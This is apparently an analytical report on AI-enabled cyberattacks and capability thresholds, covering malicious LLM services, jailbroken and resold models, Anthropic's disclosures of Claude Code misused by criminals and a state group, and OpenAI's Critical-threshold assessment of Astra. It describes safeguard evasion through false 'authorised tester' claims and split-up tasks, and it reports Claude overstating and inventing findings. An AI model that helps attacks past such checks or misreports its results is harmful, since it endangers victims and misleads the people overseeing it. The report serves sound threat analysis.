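A more useful test would run the same malware through a static scanner, a machine-learning detector and a behaviour monitor, check that each altered version still worked, and repeat the process with the best tool that doesn't use a language model. Suppose that of 1,000 AI-made variants, 600 pass the static scanner, 300 of those still work, and 15 of the working ones also escape the behaviour monitor. If the comparison tool gets 12 out of 1,000 through the same checks, the model's uplift is 3 variants per 1,000, whereas testing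 with the static scanner alone would have given a 60 percent success rate. Repeating the test a month later, after vendors had updated their products, would show whether that advantage had lasted, which is the most important result for the pace threshold.

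## Malicious AI services in underground markets

Raman and colleagues also cite research on malicious large language model (LLM) applications, which are services built on an LLM and sold or shared for crime. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this trade.

### How the researchers surveyed the market

The four researchers, all at Indiana University, searched nine underground marketplaces and forums for 145 terms related to language models. The search covered November 2022 to October 2023 and produced 13,353 listings. After filtering these with GPT-4 and checking the results by hand, they identified 25 that advertised malicious LLM applications. The 25 listings came from 11 vendors and covered 14 services.

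The researchers also searched two public platforms where anyone can host a chatbot and found 198 free equivalents. They counted a chatbot as malicious if at least one of its three answers to a malicious request was usable, for example code that compiled. Because of this low bar, most of the study's 212 applications were free chatbots, not products that criminals paid for. Of the 212, 93 percent could supply malicious code, 42 percent phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and 17 percent scam websites.

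To see what the 14 paid services did, the researchers tried to obtain them, with approval from their university's ethics board. They always asked for a free sample first. They got two services free and bought seven. One seller became suspicious and refused to deal with them. The sellers of three other services, WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, took their cryptocurrency and delivered nothing.

Lin and colleagues then identified the model behind seven of the nine services they had obtained. They identified some from source code or network traffic. For three, they trained a classifier on about 15,000 answers to recognise which of six candidate models had written a given one. Six of the seven services ran on models hosted by OpenAI, and the seventh ran on an altered version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Of the 198 free chatbots, 174 used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and only two used an open-weight model,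 so these sellers had mostly repackaged other companies' products.

### What buyers got

The AI services cost between $5 and $199 a month. The researchers compare this with a conventional computer worm priced at $399 and conclude that the AI services were a cheap source of malicious code. The comparison favors the AI services, because the worm was a finished program, while someone who buys a code generator still has to get a working program out of it.

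Price was a poor guide to quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month, and 22 percent of its answers to requests for malicious code contained code that compiled. Evil-GPT cost $10, and its figure was 57 percent. Across all nine services, the figure ranged from 5 to 67 percent.

Nearly all the code that compiled also passed the scanners on VirusTotal, which is less alarming than it sounds because newly written code has no signature for a scanner to match. The researchers also warn that their measures don't show whether the code would work in an attack. They examined 30 programs that had compiled and escaped detection, and found that four did nothing malicious.

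The researchers asked the services for exploits for two known vulnerabilities and ran the results against the affected software. Of 50 exploits, 22 compiled and none worked. Most of the 22 only printed a description of the vulnerability or fetched a web page about it. The researchers also tried 39 exploits on a training application with simple flaws built in, and seven succeeded.

The services also did poorly at phishing. In a survey, 83 people judged a mixture of honest and fraudulent messages. They recognised 78 percent of the AI-written phishing emails, compared with 69 percent of older ones that people had written without AI. For fraudulent websites, the figures were 73 and 58 percent. The survey left out sender and web addresses, which often help people spot fraud, so the absolute figures may not apply to real inboxes. Still, copying an old phishing email would have worked slightly better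 than paying for a new one, so the uplift in quality was negative against that baseline, though the services could still have saved time.

Two cryptocurrency addresses belonging to WormGPT's sellers received $28,325 in less than two months of 2023, although the researchers never got access to WormGPT and other buyers made the same complaint. The revenue is therefore evidence that criminals wanted such a tool, but not that they received one.

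### Resellers, repackagers and frauds

In November 2025, Google reported that the underground market for AI tools had matured during the year. It found several products that each helped with phishing, malware and vulnerability research, and it thought they had made attacks easier for people with little skill or money. The security company Rapid7 likewise thinks the products matter more for their usability than for their technical quality. Much of the evidence about what they can do still comes from sellers. Sophos, another security company, described a range of underground adverts from 2026 but noted that it hadn't validated the advertised abilities.

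Malicious AI services fall into roughly three kinds. Some sellers offer access to a mainstream model whose safeguards they have bypassed. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes Kriminal, a subscription chatbot that promises criminals "no filters, no guardrails". Researchers at the security firm ThreatDown found that it was reselling access to xAI's Grok model.

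Criminals also sell stolen AI accounts. Google's analysts saw access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on sale at discounts of up to 97 percent, according to a Financial Times report summarised in IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026). At the largest discount, a $200 monthly subscription costs $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company bans the account. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said this gives attackers a cost advantage because defenders pay full price for the same tools. Pogorelec's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that criminals also sell an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen API keys. These credentials let a program use a hosted model at the key owner's expense.

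Other sellers build on open-weight models, which they can run without anyone's permission. Some deliver little or nothing, as the Indiana researchers found with WormGPT. One service was both a repackaged open-weight model and close to a fraud. The Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University studied its leaked source code, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026). The service ran on an open model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to act as an AI without limits, and its answers paraphrased public articles about security. Its advert promised automatic scanning and the generation of viruses that alter their own code, but neither feature existed. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid.

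That case does not justify dismissing the whole market. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos found a subscription service called Luciferus capable of generating malware. A reseller of a strong mainstream model also provides a working product for as long as the access lasts.

### Ease of access

None of these findings shows a service inventing a new kind of attack. The sellers repackage abilities that a model already had, so the evidence is more about ease of access than ingenuity. The Berkeley pace threshold lists ease of access alongside a model's knowledge and its use of tools.

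Easier access to a model can increase crime without changing the model's test scores. Suppose 500 would-be intruders can set up a suitable model themselves, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of a successful break-in, which makes about five break-ins a year. If a convenient service brings in another 4,500 people with the same chance of success, the total rises to about 50, although the model is no more capable than before. But if four fifths of the newcomers pay a fraudster and get nothing, only 900 of them gain access and the total is about 14. An analyst who counted adverts or registered users would then badly overestimate the increase.

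To account for ease of access, a developer would have to estimate who could use its model after release, including through resellers, and how much money and skill those users would need. Developers rarely have good data on this, but they can at least avoid assuming that only people who accept the terms of service will use the model.

A developer can do more to stop a reseller if it alone holds the model's weights. On 4 January 2024, OpenAI retired two old models, and three of the nine services that Lin and colleagues had obtained stopped working. Two more disappeared when their websites shut down. FreedomGPT, which used the altered version of Llama 2, was still running in March, and Meta could not withdraw Llama 2 from people who had already downloaded it.

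A threshold that one company applies at release therefore can't restrict models that people already have or models from other companies, and a seller who loses access to one model can switch to another. Mistral, whose model the leaked Russian service used, was among the signatories of the Seoul commitments without a published framework on METR's list. Licence terms are unlikely to help. According to TechInformed, the licence for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, but criminals presumably won't do so.

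Open-weight models also follow closed ones quite closely. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, and warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder reported. Positive Technologies and ITMO estimate a lag of 5 to 13 months on cyber tasks. If a closed developer restricts a dangerous ability in January, a criminal service could plausibly offer something similar by the summer without using the restricted model. The restriction is still worthwhile because defenders can use those months to fix their systems, but it only delays the problem.

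### Kimi K3.1 Pro

For open-weight models, the decision before release matters most. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI announced in October 2026, is an unusually well-documented example. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

The British and American governments' AI testing institutes had already tested its predecessor, Kimi K3. Their July report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at developing exploits. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they were comparing underlying ability, not what an ordinary customer could get. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 substantially more reliable over long tasks than the open-weight models the company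 had tested before.

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as its training continued. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the general coding tasks.

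It then compared that version with one trained without the removal. The test uses recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system, with the software's built-in protections switched on. The model gets the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to produce a working exploit. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

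| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Whether K3.1 Pro looks safer depends on which row is the baseline. The released model fails on 19 percent of tasks, twice the 9.5 percent for the version Moonshot could have published, but it solves well over twice as many tasks as K3. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro. The removal took away 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth.

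Moonshot defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. According to AsiaOne, the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It also argues that open models help more organisations check their own software, including old programs that get little attention. Defenders do benefit, and a downloadable model might be especially useful to a hospital that can't send its code to an outside company.

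Closed frontier models are a poor baseline for ease of access, though, because their developers can monitor and ban users, and Moonshot can't do this for downloaded copies. Moonshot's rule also sets no upper limit, although an intolerable-risk threshold is supposed to identify a level of open-model capability that is too dangerous to publish. If closed models reached 99 percent on this test, the rule would permit an open model that scored 95 percent.

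The comparison with DeepSeek's model helps Moonshot more. If attackers could already download a model that solves 85.7 percent of the tasks, one that solves 81 percent adds fairly little, at least for the skills in this test. But Raman and colleagues call this reasoning a slippery slope. The best open models of late 2026 show an enormous increase over K3, which Moonshot had published only a few months earlier.

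Under a sensible threshold, evaluators would count Moonshot's removal of data as a safeguard but judge the released model on the ability it still has. For a model with open weights, they should probably also consider the 90.5 percent figure. Removing data is more durable than training a model to refuse, because the user has no refusal to strip out, but someone with enough money and expertise might train the missing skills back in. The Berkeley proposal's margin of safety is meant for this sort of uncertainty.

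It is harder to tell whether 81 percent crosses the Berkeley skill threshold. The test supplies a known vulnerability and a hint, so it measures expertise much more than ingenuity. If expertise alone is enough, a model that usually defeats the protections on current software has arguably crossed the threshold. Read literally, however, the threshold also requires ingenuity, so this test can't settle the question.

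The score makes the Indiana study less reassuring. The services of 2023 were weak largely because their underlying models were weak, and none of their 22 compiled exploits worked on the intended software. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but a seller who built the same kind of service on K3.1 Pro would offer customers a far more capable model, and Moonshot could not withdraw it.

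## Real campaigns that used AI

The criminal services of 2023 sold text and code, and buyers had to carry out the attack themselves. By mid-2025, attackers were using coding agents, which are AI systems that run commands on a computer, read the results and choose the next step. These agents can carry out much of a break-in. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed two such campaigns in 2025, both using its agent, Claude Code.

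### The extortion campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who stole organisations' data and threatened to release it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and occasionally higher.

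Claude Code helped the criminal at every stage of the campaign. It looked for vulnerable systems, assisted inside victims' networks and sorted the stolen files. It then used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and drafted a ransom note for each victim. Anthropic concluded that one person with AI could now have the impact of a whole criminal team.

The criminal set the goal, gave Claude a written guide to their preferred methods, and falsely claimed to be an authorised security tester. According to Anthropic, Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take, but three months later the company described humans as "very much in the loop" in this campaign. Both statements can be true if the criminal directed the work and left the details to Claude, but neither makes clear how often anyone reviewed Claude's choices.

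Anthropic calls this operation sophisticated, and the written guide suggests that the criminal was already experienced. A better example of a novice using AI, from the same report, is someone who sold ransomware that AI had written for them.

There is little information about what went wrong in the campaign. Some early attempts to hide the criminal's tools from security software failed, and Claude suggested alternatives. Anthropic doesn't report whether any victim paid, and the ransom notes it published are simulations, so outsiders can verify little of its account.

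### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a "handful" of the intrusions succeeded.

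The group had built software that divided an intrusion into small tasks and gave them to many copies of Claude Code. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to be testing defences for security firms. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from research to attack, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

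The estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work seems to leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part. If each intrusion took 100 hours of work, 15 of them by people, and the framework took people 200 hours to build, people would have done 215 of the 300 hours for the first intrusion, or 72 percent. But the group can reuse the framework, so after ten intrusions the human share would fall to 350 of 1,200 hours, or 29 percent. Klein thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI.

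Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside experts questioned how much the AI had contributed. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, pointed out that nobody could tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covered similar doubts. Without a baseline, the campaign shows how the attackers used Claude but not how much uplift Claude gave them, which is a serious gap for anyone setting a threshold.

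Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help defenders recognise an attack. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these privately. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Beaumont also said that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and defenders could already detect them. That is a fair criticism of the report as a guide for defenders, but it makes the campaign look more worrying in one respect, because several intrusions succeeded anyway.

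Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model when it could have used a private one. She suggested that the group wanted Anthropic to notice. If so, the campaign may be weak evidence of how state groups behave when they want to stay hidden.

### Which attackers use AI, and for what

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched 13,873 recorded actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques.

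Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare, with 560 of the 832 (67 percent) using it to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5 percent) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network. Those 54 had a higher average risk score than the rest. The score, out of 100, combined the attacker's intent and skill, the model's ability to help, and the actual or potential harm.

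The share of attackers with a medium or higher score rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The company also devised the score itself, and Claude graded one of its components, the attackers' technical sophistication.

*What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. This is some evidence that Claude supplies expertise, because beginners would normally know far fewer techniques than experts. However, an attacker can ask for help with a technique without managing to use it, and Guru and colleagues did not compare these attackers with others working without AI.

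Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already asked where such help would matter most. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), they examined more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They combined these with data on other incidents and chose seven typical attack chains, or sequences of stages from preparation to final goal. The seven were phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, two common attacks on websites, and zero-day attacks.

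Ten of Google's security experts estimated the resources needed to repeat 13 major historical attacks without AI. The attacks included Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and SolarWinds, in which spies reached many organisations through one software supplier. The aim was to find bottlenecks, defined as stages that needed at least 10 percent of an attack's total resources.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
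|---|---|---|
| Preparing malware or exploits | 9 of 13 | 36% |
| Researching the target | 7 of 13 | 19% |
| Pursuing the final goal | 5 of 13 | 18% |
| Exploiting the weakness | 4 of 13 | 10% |

These estimates are rough because only one or two experts made the initial ones for each attack. But they suggest that a model with one outstanding ability may lower the cost of an attack less than a model that is fairly useful at every stage. If AI cut only the cost of preparing malware and exploits, by 90 percent, a typical attack would still cost about two thirds as much as before. If it cut the cost of every stage by 85 percent, the attack would cost 15 percent as much.

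The exception is an attacker who can't complete one of the stages at all. A model that completes that stage for them makes the whole attack possible, even if the stage is only a small share of the attack's cost.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that existing tests focused heavily on exploiting vulnerabilities and too little on research, evasion and keeping access to a system. They concluded that AI mainly added speed and scale. The model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved only 11 of 50 challenges. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so their conclusion about ability is out of date, but their point about costs doesn't depend on that model.

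### Campaigns disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers campaigns that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that by September 2026 GTG-1002's methods had spread to every type of attacker the company investigated. Attackers could download public frameworks that did much of what GTG-1002 had built for itself, so people who couldn't build the part that Klein had called the hardest could now use it.

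A French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs many websites, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. In another campaign, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

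A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. A Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, used AI agents to search security products and network equipment for flaws. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

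People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. Greater autonomy didn't always mean greater harm, because a human directed every step in several of the most serious cases. None of these attackers used Anthropic's most capable models, so a threshold that only those models crossed would not have affected these campaigns.

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit was designed to bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals planned to use it widely, but their own errors probably hindered them. The flaw now has a patch.

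Google's researchers also described attackers whose AI agents compromised a cloud resource and then planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details. The operation took less than six hours, ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reported. But Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous end-to-end attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*.

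That changed in November. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that waited for software companies to publish patches, then automatically created and used exploits for the patched flaws. Its targets included French media, entertainment and education websites. Google believes this was the first attack in which no human took part in any stage of the intrusion, although people built and started the system. The system was fast but left many traces for investigators.

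Two smaller cases show how little skill or money an attacker may need. A beginner broke into 14 companies by giving vague instructions to Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, according to *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The beginner also left serious gaps in the work. Another hacker allegedly breached the websites of more than 100 companies for about $5,000, or less than $50 each, according to *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

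### What the models supplied

Under the Berkeley skill threshold, the beginner who breached 14 companies is the clearest example of AI supplying expertise. The extortionist probably got some expertise from AI too, but mainly used it for labour, since one person handled many victims at once.

GTG-1002 is harder to classify. A state-sponsored group presumably had skilled people already, so Claude mainly saved it time. Anthropic called the campaign highly sophisticated, which matches the Berkeley wording, but much of the sophistication was in the framework people had built. An evaluator could reasonably conclude that Claude helped with a highly sophisticated attack, or that it did routine work within one. The threshold requires only that a model assist, so the first reading seems slightly better.

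The best evidence of ingenuity comes from 2026, when attackers used AI to find or exploit flaws that nobody had documented. Anthropic says that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely novel technique, which is consistent if "novel" refers to the type of attack. The WordPress flaw was new, but finding a flaw in website software and using it to get in is an old technique. The Berkeley proposal doesn't specify whether a new flaw is enough to meet the skill threshold. If it is, the models used in these attacks had probably crossed it.

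The Russian group's malware is more relevant to the pace threshold. The group kept revising its malware until detectors missed it, whereas the laboratory studies of altered malware had no attacker doing this. Anthropic says that attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past traditional detections faster than defenders can produce them. The qualification matters because Anthropic could see what the group did but not how well the victims' other defences worked.

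### Harm from known techniques

All 13,873 actions that Guru and colleagues recorded fit existing categories in the ATT&CK catalogue. The attacker GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk attackers each used about as many, and several low-risk attackers used more. GTG-1002 stood out because its agents linked these techniques together with little human help, and the catalogue has no category for that. Someone who looked only for new techniques would have missed the most dangerous attacker in the sample.

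A threshold based on novelty has the same weakness, because the harm from an attack method depends on how often people use it as well as on how clever it is. Suppose a team of ten criminals attacks 30 organisations a year and succeeds against 10 percent of them. If each success costs the victim $1 million, the yearly damage is $3 million. With AI agents, each of the ten can run a separate operation of the same size, so together they attack 300 organisations. Even if the agents are careless and the success rate falls to 5 percent, there are 15 victims and the yearly damage rises fivefold to $15 million without any new attack method.

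The skill threshold can still cover some of this through the words "highly sophisticated", if evaluators count coordinating many ordinary steps as sophistication. They would then have to test whether a model can sustain a whole operation, which separate puzzles about vulnerabilities can't show. The skill threshold would still miss careless, high-volume crime. The new-target threshold might miss it too, since most victims in these campaigns belonged to sectors that criminals and spies had attacked for years.

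### What company disclosures leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from AI companies, which see only part of the problem. Anthropic can observe how people use Claude, but not what they do with other companies' models or with open-weight models on their own computers. The 12,000 attempts in the DeepMind study have a similar limitation, because they came from data on how hacking groups already known to Google had used its Gemini models.

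Developers also catch careless attackers more easily than careful ones. Suppose 1,000 careless attackers and 100 careful ones use a model, and the developer detects 60 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. Careful attackers make up 9 percent of all the attackers but less than 2 percent of those detected (10 of 610). If the careful attackers are also the most capable, the developer's records will make attackers look less skilled than they are.

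The choice of what to publish has the opposite effect. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found, and Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to analyse. Failed or unremarkable attempts rarely get a case study. A developer also has commercial reasons to present its models as powerful and its safeguards as effective, and its reports can only include campaigns that it eventually caught.

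Outsiders can't calculate the net effect of these biases, so the disclosures can't show how common AI-enabled attacks are or whether they are becoming more harmful. The disclosures are more useful for setting capability thresholds, because a single well-documented intrusion is enough to show that a model can do something, even if such intrusions are rare. To set a harm threshold, regulators would need data on the victims of cyberattacks, including attacks in which nobody used AI, from sources such as insurers and the firms that investigate break-ins.

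## OpenAI's Critical threshold and GPT-6 Astra

The attackers in these campaigns used models already on the market. A threshold is meant to apply before release, while the developer can still change its plans. In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its cyber threshold to an unreleased model, Astra. Within a month, it had placed Astra at the top level of its framework and released it.

### High and Critical

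OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for cyber risk, High and Critical. Both are meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations. It could do so by automating end-to-end operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that attackers could use in practice. A model reaches Critical if, with suitable tools, it can either develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention (the zero-day condition), or devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal (the end-to-end condition).

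| | High | Critical, zero-day condition | Critical, end-to-end condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The model automates the work | No human intervention | A person supplies only the goal |
| Target | Reasonably hardened systems, or useful flaws in any system | Many hardened, critical, real-world systems | Hardened targets |
| Novelty | Known methods are enough | The flaws must be unknown | The strategy must be new |

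OpenAI's High threshold covers an increase in the kinds of attacks that already happen, so it includes the careless, high-volume crime that the Berkeley skill threshold misses. The Critical threshold covers a new kind of threat and is closer to the skill threshold, but it is stricter because the model has to do the work itself. Rowan, the hypothetical model that gives experts new ideas but can't carry them out, would probably cross the Berkeley threshold but not Critical.

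OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have them during development, whether or not it plans a release, partly because such a model could attack OpenAI's own infrastructure.

### From High to Critical in nine months

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach High. Its models had improved quickly at capture-the-flag exercises, in which a participant breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. In SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features*, Allan Liska, an analyst at Recorded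 Future, warned against overhyping the danger and said that organisations following best practice could still cope with the threats of the time.

OpenAI's December announcement, *Strengthening cyber resilience*, described the High threshold differently from the framework. One of its examples was a model that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. This is close to the Critical threshold, which mainly adds the requirements that the model work alone and succeed against many critical systems.

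OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in February 2026. Its assessment of Astra then moved quickly:

- On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results.
- On 18 August, it reported that it had slowed some training and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold.
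- On 28 August, it restarted that run.
- On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold.
- On 3 September, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

Two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, followed on 22 September, and OpenAI treats both as High. GPT-6.2 Astra came in November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again includes tests for Critical cyber capability. A rating below Critical would be hard to defend, because GPT-6.2 Astra did at least as well as GPT-6 Astra in a later British government test.

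### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

OpenAI's 7 August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), said that the company could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold, and that it was tightening security on that basis. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because the developer acts unless its evaluators can show that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, rather than waiting for them to show that it has.

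The rule makes sense when a false alarm costs much less than missing a model that is over the threshold. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30 percent chance that a model is over the threshold. Delaying work until security is stronger would cost $200 million. Continuing without the extra security would cause $1 billion of expected damage if the model is over the threshold, and none if it isn't. The expected cost of continuing is therefore $300 million, so the delay is worth it even though the model is probably under the threshold. With these figures, the developer should delay whenever the probability is above 20 percent.

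OpenAI gave no probability, though, and without one it isn't clear what "cannot rule out" commits a company to. Its framework treats any one-off test of a model as a lower bound on what people might later get it to do. Taken strictly, this means no test can rule out Critical, so in practice somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough.

The ratings of Sol and Luna a few weeks later show where OpenAI drew that line. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, found "sufficient evidence" that both were below Critical. The published reasons include only automated tests, in which GPT-6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already rated High. Relying on these tests seems reasonable for a model that is no better than its predecessor, but they would be weak evidence for one that had improved a lot.

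### Tests on known flaws

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence that led the company to replace "cannot rule out" with a firm rating, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more detail.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known vulnerabilities in a browser component. For each one, the model gets the source code, the patch and a short description of the flaw, and tries to produce a working exploit. The score counts the best results from five attempts, so it doesn't show that Astra succeeds every time. A model that succeeded on half its attempts would get full credit on about 97 percent of the tasks.

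Contamination, meaning that the training data included material about the test, may also have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different published flaw from its training data.

OpenAI therefore built a newer test from 20 serious vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded 31.5 percent of the time, GPT-6 Sol 5.5 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Luna never.

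The fall from 100 to 31.5 percent should not be attributed entirely to contamination, because the scoring also appears to differ. ExploitBench counts the best of five attempts, whereas the 31.5 percent is presumably an average over repeated attempts, since 31.5 percent of 20 tasks isn't a whole number. If each attempt had an independent 31.5 percent chance of success, the model would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 85 percent of tasks. The real figure would probably be lower, because some flaws are harder than others and attempts on the same flaw tend to fail together.

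Neither test directly shows that Astra meets a Critical condition. Both measure how well the model builds exploits for flaws that others had already found, which is only part of the zero-day condition. However, Astra also found and used two zero-days while working on the newer test's tasks, which is evidence the test was not designed to produce.

### Tests on unknown flaws

The expert assessments are more relevant to the zero-day condition. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a browser and the core of an operating system, both hardened and widely used, and told it to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities. They supervised for safety and checked the results but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

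Astra produced a working exploit for the operating system within 12 hours and one for the browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the public release, which took another 12 hours.

This is strong evidence that Astra could exploit zero-days in hardened software with hardly any help. It is weaker evidence that Astra could do so in "many" critical systems, since there were only two targets. A human also corrected the browser version, though this was a small intervention that a competent attacker could easily have made.

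Irregular, the outside testing company that also assessed Kimi K3, tested Astra on a wider range of targets. In its test of real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

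That result seems to conflict with OpenAI's own, because both conditions for Critical require hardened targets. The two organisations may have used different standards of hardening, or Astra may have had more time and computing power in OpenAI's tests. It isn't clear from the published accounts which explanation is right.

OpenAI had less evidence on the end-to-end condition when it made its decision. Irregular tested Astra on ten long attack scenarios, and Astra completed nine at least once, with an average success rate of 59 percent. These results show that Astra could sustain an operation, but not that its strategies were novel.

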